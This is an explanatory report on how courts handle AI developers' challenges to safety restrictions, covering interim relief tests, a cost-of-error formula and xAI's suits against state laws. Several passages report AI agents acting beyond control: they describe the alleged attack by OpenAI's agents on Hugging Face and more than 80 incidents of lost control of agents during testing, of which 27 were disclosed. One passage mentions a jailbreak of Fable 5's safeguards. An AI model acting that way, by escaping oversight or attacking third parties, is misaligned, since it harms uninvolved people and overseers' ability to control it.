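# Preventing regulatory deadlock when AI developers contest safety restrictions in court

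## What a court challenge to an AI safety restriction involves

Governments have begun to restrict artificial intelligence, and some companies have challenged the limits in court. A safety restriction is any statute, rule, order or fine meant to prevent harm by limiting how a developer may build, release or use an AI system. A developer who thinks a restriction is unlawful can ask a judge to block or cancel it, and the case may then pass between regulator, trial court and appeal court for months or years. During that time, the developer may or may not be allowed to run the system. Courts and legislatures developed most of the law on this interim period for medicines, pesticides and mergers, long before anyone applied it to AI.

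### Three routes to court

A developer can challenge a statute itself by suing the official who would enforce it, usually a state attorney general. It argues that the legislature had no power to pass the law because, for example, the law compels speech or takes property without compensation, or because federal law overrides it. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes one such suit, which xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, brought before the state had enforced the law. A federal trial judge decides first, a circuit court hears the appeal, and the Supreme Court may then take the case. The judge considers whether the legislature could lawfully impose such a duty, so whether any particular system is dangerous may hardly come up. The judge can forbid the state to enforce all or part of the law.

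A developer can also ask a court to review an agency's action, whether that is a general rule, an order against one company or a fine. The US Commerce Department's action against the developer Anthropic in June 2026 is an example of an order against one company. Anthropic had released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Late that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive that suspended access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic argued that the order's scope left it no choice but to disable both models for all users (Fortune, 2026). The department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, nineteen days after the directive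 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Export controls are an unusual example, because Congress exempted most decisions under the main export-control statute from ordinary court review. That leaves a developer mostly with constitutional claims, or with the claim that officials exceeded their powers. An order from a safety regulator would normally be open to ordinary review.

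Sometimes the government goes to court first. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over a July attack by its AI agents (models acting with little human direction) on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two old, general bodies of law, unfair competition and public nuisance. The state wants orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it can prove, restitution, and any profits from the conduct, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says it has been tightening its test environments and monitoring. No regulator has set the terms of a restriction in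 this case, so a trial judge will write them if the state wins.

If a statute or agency order already restricts the developer, the developer has to persuade a judge to lift it, and delay tends to favour the government unless the judge suspends the restriction. If the government sues instead, the developer faces no new restriction until a judge grants an order, so delay favours the developer.

The route of a challenge also limits the remedies available to the court. If an agency decision is flawed, a court can order remand without vacatur, which sends the decision back to the agency but leaves it in force until the agency acts again. Most US suits by AI developers so far attack statutes, and a federal court cannot send a statute back to a legislature for a better explanation. Evidence from agency cases therefore applies only partly to AI.

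There is little record of court challenges to AI safety restrictions. *Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson et al., 2026) covers 559 US federal court opinions, up to April 2026, in which AI was central to the dispute. Government bodies made up about 6% of plaintiffs and 7% of defendants. The researchers began with a category for disputes over safety and certification but found no litigation to put in it. Their sample leaves out state courts, where California has sued OpenAI. Government defendants in the sample include agencies sued over matters unrelated to safety, so 7% is a generous upper bound on the share of federal cases that challenge safety restrictions.

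### Judicial review and merits appeal

What a court can do with a regulator's decision depends on the type of challenge. In judicial review, the court checks whether the decision was lawful and reasoned, but does not decide the matter afresh. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a court sets aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious", or beyond the agency's powers, and it normally considers only the evidence the agency had at the time. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges decide for themselves what the statute means, but they are still reluctant to overrule the agency's technical judgments. In a merits appeal, a tribunal may replace the regulator's decision with its own. For example, the British tribunal that hears appeals against data-protection fines can change the amount.

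The dispute over Fable 5 illustrates the difference. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak, a method of bypassing the model's safeguards. The company replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor software vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It added that outside testers, including the US government, had helped probe the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch.

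If a court with ordinary powers had heard this case on judicial review, the judge would have asked whether the department had considered those points and whether its reasons connected the evidence to a ban on all foreign access. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the concern, so the department might well have lost on its reasons alone, even if it was right about the jailbreak. It could then have reissued the order with a fuller explanation. On a merits appeal, the tribunal would have heard from the testers, judged for itself how serious the technique was, and perhaps narrowed the order to the model's cybersecurity functions.

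Judicial review usually involves a shorter hearing, but it can leave the underlying disagreement unresolved and lead to a second case. A merits appeal takes longer but may settle the dispute in a single case. It also needs a tribunal that can weigh technical evidence about AI, and Yu and Hutson doubt that ordinary courts are equipped to certify AI systems as safe. The same doubt applies to government suits, where the judge has to write the safety terms.

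### Two costs of a long dispute

Wrongful operation is the period when a system runs free of a restriction that the courts eventually uphold. Wrongful restriction is the period when a system is held back by a restriction that the courts eventually strike down. Regulatory deadlock is a dispute that lasts long enough for either to do serious damage before anyone can know which one is occurring.

If a case lasts two years and the judge suspends the restriction at the outset, the public goes without its protection for those two years, even if the appeal court eventually upholds it. If the judge leaves the restriction in place and the appeal court strikes it down, the developer has been wrongly restricted for the same period. A longer case prolongs the harm from a mistaken interim decision, whichever side bears it. Shortening cases therefore helps both sides in expectation, though it seldom helps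 the side that currently benefits from the wait.

Wrongly restricting an AI system hurts the developer and its customers, and the harm can spread well beyond the restriction's target. Anthropic's American customers, for example, lost access to two models because of an order about foreign nationals. Wrongly letting a system operate can instead hurt people with no part in the lawsuit. California argues, in part, that businesses and members of the public should not have to pay to protect themselves against a company's experiments.

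"Wrongful" describes the legal outcome, not the danger. A court may strike down an order because the agency explained it badly, even if the system was unsafe. If the agency then issues a better order and wins, the system's operation in the months between counts as wrongful. Some disputes end without an answer, as when Commerce lifted its controls on Fable 5 without settling whether the nineteen days had been lawful.

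When the government sues to impose a restriction, none exists until the judge orders it, so the nearest equivalent of wrongful operation is the time from filing to that order.

### The steps of a dispute

A dispute over an agency's decision can run through six steps: the decision, an interim ruling, a ruling on the merits, a remand, a new decision and a second ruling. A round runs from a decision to the court ruling on it, so these six steps make two rounds.

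Delay can start before a regulator makes a decision, because it has to find out what a system does and the developer holds most of the evidence. California announced its investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later. The California Attorney General alleges that the company answered with little beyond public material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. According to Xinhua, the state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, of which it had made 27 public. If that is right, a regulator relying on public information would have known about roughly a third of the incidents.

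The next step is interim relief, a temporary court order that determines which rules apply until the court decides the case. It may be a preliminary injunction, which bars a party, here usually the government, from taking specified actions during the case, or a stay, which suspends a rule, order or judgment during review. In some legal systems, filing an appeal suspends the contested decision without a court order, which is known as suspensory effect. Either side can usually appeal the interim ruling separately, and the main case may pause during that appeal.

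At the merits stage, delay comes from access to confidential material, expert evidence and open questions of law. Some questions cannot be answered early. Sokhansanj points out that whether a disclosure law takes a developer's trade secrets depends on how much detail the law requires. If the enforcing official has issued no guidance, the judge has little basis for deciding this. Appeals add more time, and a higher court may return the case to the trial judge with one issue still to resolve.

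If the agency loses, the court will usually order a remand, which sends the decision back to the agency to make again. The court may also order vacatur, which cancels the decision in the meantime. Courts often set no deadline for the new decision. The agency may need new tests and, for a rule, another period of public comment, and an election may have changed who runs the agency. The new decision can also be challenged, on grounds that did not exist the first time. US law sets no general limit on how many times this can happen.

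A suit against a statute has fewer steps, since there is no agency to remand to. The dispute can still repeat, because a legislature may amend the law during the case or after losing it, and the amended law can be challenged in a new suit.

### Litigation time and model time

AI models change quickly compared with this timetable. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, tracks their progress using their "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow tenfold in a year and thirty-two-fold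 in eighteen months, which would not be an unusual length for a contested case.

People close to the field have misjudged this pace. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that horizons grew a little less than fourfold a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026, when the leading model managed tasks of about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated a newer model at about 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative. An agency that drafted a rule in 2025 based on the older trend would have been further off.

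The individual estimates are rough. The 95% interval around that 12-hour figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The growth rate seems more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, varied the treatment of the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% change in the doubling time in either direction would still leave annual growth between roughly eightfold and thirteenfold. ErnestScribbler also warns that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could not be tested with the available data. Time horizons also don't measure danger. METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and describes them as much cleaner than real work. For a court, the figure matters as a guide to how fast evidence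 about a model goes out of date.

Release dates also suggest that a model may be replaced before a court rules on it. Claude Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after Opus 4.5, by Cotra's count. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had already released Fable 5.1 by 9 November, when *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its replacement. If Anthropic had contested the June directive and won a ruling in five months, which would be fast, the ruling would have concerned a model two versions old.

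A court may rule on a safety restriction only after the developer has replaced the restricted model. If the order named that one model, it does not cover the successor, and the agency must start again. If the order covered a class of models that includes the successor, the evidence before the court still describes the older model, because judicial review is normally based on what the agency knew when it decided. The court may also dismiss the case as moot, meaning that a ruling would no longer have any practical effect. A few months of wrongful restriction can take up most of a model's commercial life, and winning the case restores little of it to the developer. If the court upholds the restriction after the model has been superseded, the ruling comes too late to protect the public from any harm the model has already done.

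Older versions of a model often stay in use for a time after they are replaced, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep running it. Suits against statutes also become outdated more slowly, because a statute usually covers a class of developers or models, including later releases. Even in those suits, a judge weighing how burdensome a duty is, or how real the danger behind it is, will be working from evidence about models that their makers have since replaced.

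## Whether the restriction applies while the case is running

A court may take years to decide whether a safety restriction is lawful, and some rule has to apply in the meantime. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), a case about the scope of injunctions, Justice Brett Kavanaugh called the status of a major new law during those years "immensely important" in its own right. If a developer will replace an AI model within months, the interim rule may be the only one that ever affects that model.

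A statute or treaty usually determines whether filing a challenge suspends the restriction. A judge can often depart from that default, but the side that wants the change has to ask for it, carries the burden of proof, and is subject to the default until the judge rules. Suppose a regulator bans a model that would have sold for five months, and a judge needs two months to rule on interim relief. If filing suspends the ban, the developer keeps selling and the regulator has to ask for an exception. If filing does not suspend it, the developer loses two of its five months of sales even if the judge then suspends the ban.

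### What filing a challenge does

American workplace safety law suspends the deadline for fixing a hazard while an employer contests the citation in good faith. Under 29 U.S.C. 659(b), the period the citation sets for fixing the hazard does not begin until a review commission enters a final order. An employer can therefore leave a machine unguarded until the commission rules, without asking a judge, and the government cannot penalise it for the delay. Congress excluded contests brought solely to gain time or avoid penalties. Because that exclusion depends on the employer's motive, an employer with an arguable case will probably escape it, even if it is likely to lose.

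Britain gives data-protection appeals the same effect but lets the regulator opt out. Under the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), the Commissioner can issue an enforcement notice that requires a company to change how it uses personal data or, in some cases, to stop using it. Such a notice could apply to an AI model built on personal data. The company need not comply before the time for appealing runs out or, if it appeals, before the appeal ends. The Commissioner can avoid both rules by declaring the matter urgent and giving reasons, in which case the company may have as little as 24 hours to comply. Section 164 of the Act then allows the company to ask a court to cancel the urgency statement or move the deadline, and the court's decision on that request is final.

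Under Article 278 of EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016), challenging an EU act in court does not automatically suspend it, but the court may suspend it if it thinks the circumstances require it. The law firm CMS explains in *EU General Court suspends state aid recovery* that there is no automatic suspension because EU law presumes the institutions' acts to be lawful. xAI therefore got no automatic pause when it sued in February 2026 to annul a European Commission decision and the fines attached to it, in the action summarised in EUR-Lex's *X.AI Holdings v Commission* (2026).

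In the EU, a restriction can stay in force even after a challenger wins in the lower court. If that court annuls a regulation and the losing side appeals, the annulment takes effect only if and when the higher court dismisses the appeal. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, applied this rule to import duties on aluminium foil in *Commission / Rusal Armenal* (2014), although the company could still ask for interim relief. A general EU rule on AI that the lower court found unlawful might therefore bind developers until the appeal is decided. This delay does not apply to decisions addressed to a single company.

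Legislatures can change whether an order applies by default during a court challenge, and Congress once did so for a reason that bears on AI. Until 1996, a foreign national who challenged a deportation order could usually stay in the country until the court ruled. The Supreme Court explained in *Nken v. Holder* (2009, reproduced on FindLaw) that deportation would have ended the challenge, because courts lost the power to hear a case once the person had left. In 1996, Congress allowed these cases to continue from abroad and abolished the automatic stay, since people who won could now return.

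By that logic, whether a restriction applies while the case is running should depend on what a late victory is worth. For AI, this test favors neither side, because a ruling that comes after the model is obsolete is worth little to either. A legislature therefore has to judge which side would be harmed more by winning too late, probably separately for different kinds of restriction.

### The American tests

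US law has no general rule that a lawsuit suspends the statute or order it challenges, so a developer will usually have to ask a judge to suspend the restriction during the case. A developer challenging a statute will normally seek a preliminary injunction. Under the leading U.S. Supreme Court case, *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), it must show that it is likely to succeed on the merits, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest.

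Success on the merits means winning the legal argument, regardless of how hazardous the model is, and the developer does not need to be certain to win. *An Empirical Look at Preliminary Injunctions* (2017), a comment on environmental cases, notes that courts have worded the standard in several ways but largely agree on its substance.

Irreparable harm is harm that a later judgment cannot put right. The lower courts in the sonar case accepted a "possibility" of such harm, but the Supreme Court said that it must be likely. Damages can ordinarily make up for lost sales, but governments are often immune from damages claims, and some US courts treat unrecoverable losses as irreparable. This matters to AI developers because their most obvious loss is revenue.

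To weigh the hardships, the judge compares what each side would suffer if the interim ruling went against it. The Navy won in the Supreme Court on this factor and on the public interest, and the Court never decided whether the conservation groups were right about the law. Senior officers had predicted that the limits would spoil realistic training. The appeal court had dismissed this as speculative because the Navy had never trained under those limits. The Supreme Court replied that the change a plaintiff seeks in a defendant's conduct is nearly always untried, and it deferred to the officers. A regulator could defend its predictions about an AI system in the same way, but it might get less deference, because the Court relied heavily on a tradition of respect for military judgment.

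One remark in the sonar case may help a regulator more. The Court thought it relevant that the Navy had used sonar in those waters for 40 years, so this was not a new activity with completely unknown effects. Releasing a new AI model is much closer to that kind of new activity.

A developer challenging an agency's order will usually ask for a stay. *Nken* lists four factors: a strong showing of likely success, irreparable injury to the applicant without a stay, substantial injury to other parties if the court grants one, and the public interest. Chief Justice John Roberts described the first two as the most critical. The last two merge when the government is the opponent. The decision is at the judge's discretion, so even an applicant that proves irreparable injury has no right to a stay.

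The government relies on the same factors when it loses. If a trial judge blocks a statute, the state can ask the appeal court, and then the Supreme Court, to stay the injunction, which would bring the statute back into force. The state has an advantage in showing irreparable injury. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated in the CASA case that a state suffers such injury whenever a court stops it from carrying out its statutes, whereas a developer has to prove its injury with evidence.

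Kavanaugh wrote in the same case that the harms are often very weighty on both sides of a major dispute, which leaves judges to rely on their preliminary view of who will win. If he is right, whether an AI restriction applies during the case will often depend on a quick reading of constitutional or administrative law, and evidence about the system's dangers may matter little. The Supreme Court seldom gives reasons for its orders on such applications, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, points out, so a developer may learn that a restriction is back in force without learning why.

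It is also unclear how often these early predictions are right. In *Nken*, Justice Anthony Kennedy complained that no party had supplied data on how many stays courts granted or how often the people who received them went on to win.

### The European test

The EU's General Court, which hears most companies' challenges first, restated its conditions for interim relief in *Spain v Commission* (2025), a case about coach services. The applicant must show both a prima facie case, meaning arguments that look serious at first sight, and urgency, meaning that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable damage before the judgment. The judge also weighs all the interests involved. Spain failed on urgency. The merits test looks easier to meet than in the United States, since a serious argument is enough even if the other side is more likely to win.

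A dispute over Amazon's advertising shows how much the weighing of interests can matter. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on very large online platforms, including publishing an archive of their advertisements. Amazon argued that the Commission had wrongly classified it as one. In September 2023, the General Court's president suspended the archive duty for Amazon in *Amazon Services Europe v Commission* (2023). The Commission appealed, and six months later the vice-president of the CJEU reversed the order in *Commission v Amazon* (2024).

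The vice-president accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm without a suspension. Amazon still lost, because it had not shown a threat to its existence or long-term development, and because a suspension could delay the law's aims for several years. Landauro (2024) reported in *Amazon loses court fight to suspend EU tech rules' ad clause* that the judge held that the legislature's interests prevailed over Amazon's "material interests". A large AI developer would struggle to distinguish its position from Amazon's. A small company with one product might do better, because it could more plausibly argue that a ban would destroy it.

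Applicants sometimes win a suspension. CMS describes a case in which the General Court suspended the recovery of about €4.1 million in state aid from a Spanish club. *The availability of interim measures before the General Court*, an article in *Common Market Law Review*, finds that recent judgments apply the conditions more flexibly, although suspension remains an exception.

EU regulators can also impose their own interim measures before deciding a case. In June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI assistants. It had opened its investigation only in December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). This was a competition case rather than a safety case, but it shows how quickly a regulator can act when an AI market is changing fast. The Commission's competition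 chief, Teresa Ribera, said that competition in such markets "can be lost long before a final decision", as quoted in EUbusiness' *Meta must restore access to WhatsApp to AI rivals says EU*.

The Commission had to show a prima facie infringement and a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition, which is close to the test a company must meet to get a suspension. It had rarely used this power, according to *A rare show of force*, a commentary by the law firm Houthoff. The General Court suspended one such order in 2001, which Houthoff thinks probably contributed to nearly two decades of disuse. Meta has now gone to court as well (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026, *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*), but under Article 278 its filing does not suspend the order.

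### A formula for weighing two mistakes

American judges have a short formula for the problem. Judge Richard Posner took it from work by the law professor John Leubsdorf and applied it in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products*, a commercial case from the 1980s. *Remand Without Vacatur in a Changing Environment* (2023), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, sets it out. The judge should grant interim relief only if

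P × (applicant's harm without relief) > (1 − P) × (other side's harm with relief)

where P is the probability that the applicant will win the case. The reasoning is about mistakes. If the judge refuses relief and the applicant later wins, the applicant has suffered for nothing, and the chance of this is P. If the judge grants relief and the applicant later loses, the other side has suffered for nothing, and the chance of that is 1 − P. The judge picks the course with the lower expected cost of error. When a developer applies, the left side is the expected cost of wrongful restriction, and the right side is the expected cost of wrongful operation.

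Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of winning. Keeping the restriction in force would do it 50 units of harm, and suspending the restriction would do the public 30. Weighting each harm by that side's chance of winning gives 0.3 × 50 = 15 for the developer and 0.7 × 30 = 21 for the public, so the judge should refuse to suspend the restriction. If the harm to the public is only 20, its weighted harm falls to 14 and the judge should grant the suspension. The break-even probability is the public's harm divided by the sum of the two harms, which is 37.5% in the first case and about 28.6% in the second.

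In the second case, the formula suspends a restriction for a developer that will probably lose. A court following *Winter* literally would refuse, because *Winter* requires likely success as a separate condition, and a larger harm cannot make up for a weaker case. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in dissent, preferred a sliding scale that let a very strong case make up for a lower likelihood of harm. The formula also lets a larger harm make up for a weaker case. The European test is more compatible with this approach because it requires less on the merits and openly weighs the interests involved.

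The expected length of the case can also change the answer. Length would make no difference if both harms grew steadily, but an AI developer's loss probably stops growing when its model becomes obsolete. Suppose the developer loses 10 units a month for five months, or 50 in total, while the public loses 2 units a month for as long as the system runs. With the same 30% chance that the developer wins, its expected loss from being refused relief is 15 units (30% of 50). If the case will take ten months, the public's expected loss from granting relief is 14 units (70% of 20), so the judge should grant it. If the case will take fifteen months, the public's expected loss rises to 21 units, so the judge should refuse. The answer changes at just under eleven months. This assumes that the system stays in use after the developer has stopped earning much from it, as models with downloadable weights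 often do.

### Harms that are hard to price

The calculation depends on estimates of the harm to each side, and these differ in quality. A developer can document lost revenue with contracts and sales records. The harm to the public may be a small chance of something very bad, with no past cases from which to estimate it. Suppose the figure of 30 stands for a 1% chance of a loss worth 3,000. If the true chance is 0.5%, the figure halves and the judge should grant relief. If it is 2%, the figure doubles and the application is hopeless. No expert could reliably tell those probabilities apart for a newly released model, yet the ruling depends on which is right. A judge who trusts the better-documented number will tend to side with the developer.

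A judge could allow for this by leaning towards caution, as *Remand Without Vacatur in a Changing Environment* argues for environmental rules. When one mistake could do far more damage than the other and would be irreversible, a small error in the forecast is enough to make the cautious choice better. The essay also notes that the appeal court meant Posner's formula to help judges without replacing their judgment. But if judges leaned towards caution as a general rule, a regulator could win every interim hearing by alleging a catastrophe. A judge could at least require the regulator to explain how the system would cause the harm and what evidence supports each step.

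Developers reply that their own losses can be irreversible too. Once a company has published a trade secret, no judgment can make it secret again, and xAI made a version of this argument against California's training-data law. In the Amazon case, the CJEU accepted that irreparable harm was likely. US courts have also generally treated even a short loss of free speech as irreparable injury since *Elrod v. Burns* in 1976. A developer that can present a safety duty as compelled speech will therefore find it much easier to get an injunction than one that complains about compliance costs.

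This reply is strongest against duties to publish, because a single disclosure permanently destroys a secret, while a judge who postpones the duty usually delays public access by only some months. It is weaker against limits on release, where most of the developer's loss is money and the danger continues as long as the system runs.

A judge may also reduce both harms at once. For a disclosure duty, the court could order the developer to give the information to the regulator in confidence and suspend only the duty to publish it. For a limit on release, it could let existing customers keep using a model while barring new ones, or block only the functions that worry the regulator. The judge would need to understand the system well enough to divide it up in this way.

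### One developer exempt, its rivals still bound

Since June 2025, federal judges have had less power to suspend a restriction for everybody. Three trial judges had barred officials from enforcing President Trump's executive order against birthright citizenship anywhere in the country. According to SCOTUSblog's *Trump v. CASA, Inc* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that such universal injunctions probably exceed the powers Congress gave federal courts in 1789. An injunction may go no further than necessary to give complete relief to each plaintiff entitled to sue.

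Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion illustrates the rule with a neighbour who plays loud music at night. If one resident sues, the judge can order the music off, which benefits the whole street. But only the resident who sued can enforce the order, so if the noise starts again, any other resident has to bring a separate case. With most AI restrictions, it is easier to limit relief to the party that sued. If one developer wins an injunction against a disclosure law, the attorney general can still enforce the law against every other developer.

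Before this ruling, a government loss in any one court could suspend a restriction for the whole industry. If five developers sue in five courts, each with a 30% chance of an injunction, and the judges decide independently, the chance that at least one grants an injunction is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. With universal injunctions, the restriction would therefore probably be suspended for every developer, even though each judge would probably leave it in place. With party-limited injunctions, only the developers that won would escape it, on average one or two of the five.

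Exempting one company usually exposes the public to less harm than exempting all of them, so the right side of the inequality shrinks and each application becomes easier to grant. Judges may therefore grant narrower relief more often. But the danger a company poses may not be proportional to its market share. The company with the most to gain from suing could have the riskiest system, and exempting it alone might remove most of the protection.

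The exemption also gives the winning developer a commercial advantage, because it can release a product while its rivals are still testing theirs or filling in reports. Each rival then has a reason to sue as well. A developer cannot rely on a competitor's victory over the federal government, because the government may reargue a point it lost to someone else. Kavanaugh warned that a federal law might apply "for some businesses but not others", and he expected the Supreme Court to settle the interim position nationally in important cases. In his view, trial judges now control mainly the first few weeks.

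Challengers can still seek wider relief. They can bring a class action on behalf of all affected developers if they meet the procedural requirements, or ask a court to set aside a federal agency's rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, though the Court expressly left open whether courts have that power. The Court also did not decide whether an association can win relief for members its complaint does not name, which matters to an industry whose trade groups often sue. SCOTUSblog points out that complete relief for one plaintiff may sometimes have to benefit others, and the Court left the lower courts to work out when. A court might still block an agency rule for everyone at once, but it will usually block a state statute for only one plaintiff at a time unless it certifies a class.

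## Lawsuits by AI developers against state and federal restrictions

xAI asked federal judges to block three state AI laws between December 2025 and July 2026. These suits supply most of the evidence about what happens to an AI restriction while a developer fights it. Anthropic has also fought the US defense department in two courts, but over what the military may buy, not over a safety rule. No court has given a final ruling in any of the three state cases, so they are evidence about the interim period only.

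| | California (*xAI v. Bonta*) | Colorado (*xAI v. Weiser*) | Minnesota (*xAI v. Ellison*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed the law | September 2024 | 2024 | May 2026 |
| Date set for the law to take effect | 1 January 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 1 August 2026 |
| xAI sued | 29 December 2025 | 9 April 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| First interim ruling | 4 March 2026: injunction refused | 27 April 2026: enforcement paused by agreement | 31 July 2026: emergency order refused |
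| Days from suit to that ruling | 65 | 18 | 4 |
| Later rulings | None; appeal argued 18 November | None known | 4 September: injunction refused (day 39). 2 October: appeal court grants one (day 67) |
| Did the law apply during the suit? | Yes, throughout | No | Yes, from 1 August to 2 October |
| Early December 2026 | Awaiting the appeal court | New law due on 1 January 2027 | Injunction in place during the appeal |

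### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013 requires developers who offer a generative AI system to Californians to post a high-level summary of its training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) counts twelve topics that the summary must cover, including who owns the datasets, whether they contain personal or copyrighted material, and whether and why the developer cleaned the data. The law is only loosely a safety restriction, but *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the law (CAIDP), gives a safety reason for it. According to the page, removing certain material from training data is probably the best safeguard against AI help with chemical or biological weapons, and outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done so. A high-level summary might not show whether a developer has removed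 the material.

Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* sets out xAI's case against California's law on sharing AI training data. xAI says it keeps its choice of datasets secret because the choice gives it an advantage over rivals. It argues that the law takes this property without compensation, compels it to speak, and is too vague to follow. xAI had fifteen months' notice and sued three days before the law took effect. It did not ask for a preliminary injunction until 16 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), so the law would apply for some weeks whatever the judge decided.

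Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less strongly than political speech, and he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), which dates the order a day later, quotes his criticism that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He also saw "a distinct possibility" that the company would prevail, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). That possibility was not enough, because the test from the sonar case requires a likely win. A judge using Posner's formula would also have considered how much harm xAI would suffer without an injunction if its challenge was right.

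xAI might have struggled with that question too. California's lawyers say it has not identified any specific trade secret that the law would make it publish. The disclosure that xAI did post names only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. As long as the state accepts summaries at that level, the irreversible loss has probably not happened. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about what to collect. The harder question is how much more the state could demand, and Judge Danielle Forrest put it to California's lawyer when the appeal court, the Ninth Circuit, heard the case on 18 November.

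That hearing came eight and a half months after Bernal's ruling, and the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the main case during the appeal, which concerns only whether xAI should have temporary relief. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with him, the case will return to his court about a year after xAI filed it, with the constitutional claims still undecided. If xAI eventually wins, California will have wrongly restricted it for at least eleven months, though the burden is probably light because xAI has already posted its summary.

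### Colorado's discrimination law

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make or heavily influence important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing and credit. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, developers had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination and publish how they evaluated their systems. If they discovered that a system had discriminated or probably had, they had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Each violation could cost $20,000.

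xAI sued 82 days before the law was due to take effect. It argued that building a model is a form of expression, so the duty to prevent discrimination would force it to alter its training data and instructions to suit the state's views. It also objected that the law exempted AI uses that increase diversity, that its key terms were vague, and that it reached transactions outside Colorado. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) calls this the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI.

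Colorado's officials had little desire to defend the law as it stood. Governor Jared Polis had wanted changes since he signed it and had published a plan for a replacement in March, before xAI sued. Attorney General Philip Weiser, the defendant, had called the law "really problematic". Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department therefore jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines in the case, and a magistrate judge agreed four days later. Under the order, the state cannot investigate or penalise anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. Because both sides agreed, the judge did not have to decide who was likely to win or what harm either side would suffer.

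Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law drops the "high-risk" category and sets transparency, record-keeping and consumer-rights duties for automated tools that materially influence important decisions. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* notes that, for the first three years, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix an alleged violation before taking action. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's suit delays it.

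xAI's lawsuit could well delay enforcement of the replacement law too. LawFuel, a legal news site, reports that the April pause covers the replacement and that xAI must file its injunction motion within 28 days of the state finishing its rules. Bloomberg Law reported that either final rules or replacement legislation would start the clock, which would have put the deadline in June. If LawFuel is right and the attorney general finishes the rules on the legal deadline of 1 January, xAI could file as late as 29 January. If the judge then took 47 days to rule, as the California judge did after xAI's motion there, the ruling would come in mid-March, and the state could not act on any violation before the end of that month. The law would have been in effect for three months with no penalty for ignoring it, and a slower judge would lengthen that period.

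Until then, the pause has probably made little practical difference. The 2024 law was not due to apply until 30 June, and the legislature had replaced it by then. Before xAI sued, legislators had also postponed the law once from February 2026, according to HR Dive (2026). The legislature therefore caused most of the delay in protecting the public. The lawsuit may have added pressure, but Polis's plan predated the suit.

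Colorado's agreement avoided a contested hearing, but a court may never decide whether the 2024 law was lawful. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, notes that the new law removes many of the provisions that xAI challenged, which may make some or all of its claims moot. Without a ruling, nobody would know whether the delay spared developers an unlawful burden or deprived the public of a lawful protection. The agreement also seems to cover every company, since Bloomberg Law describes the law itself as paused. After the Supreme Court's decision on universal injunctions, a single developer would struggle to win relief that broad if the state opposed it.

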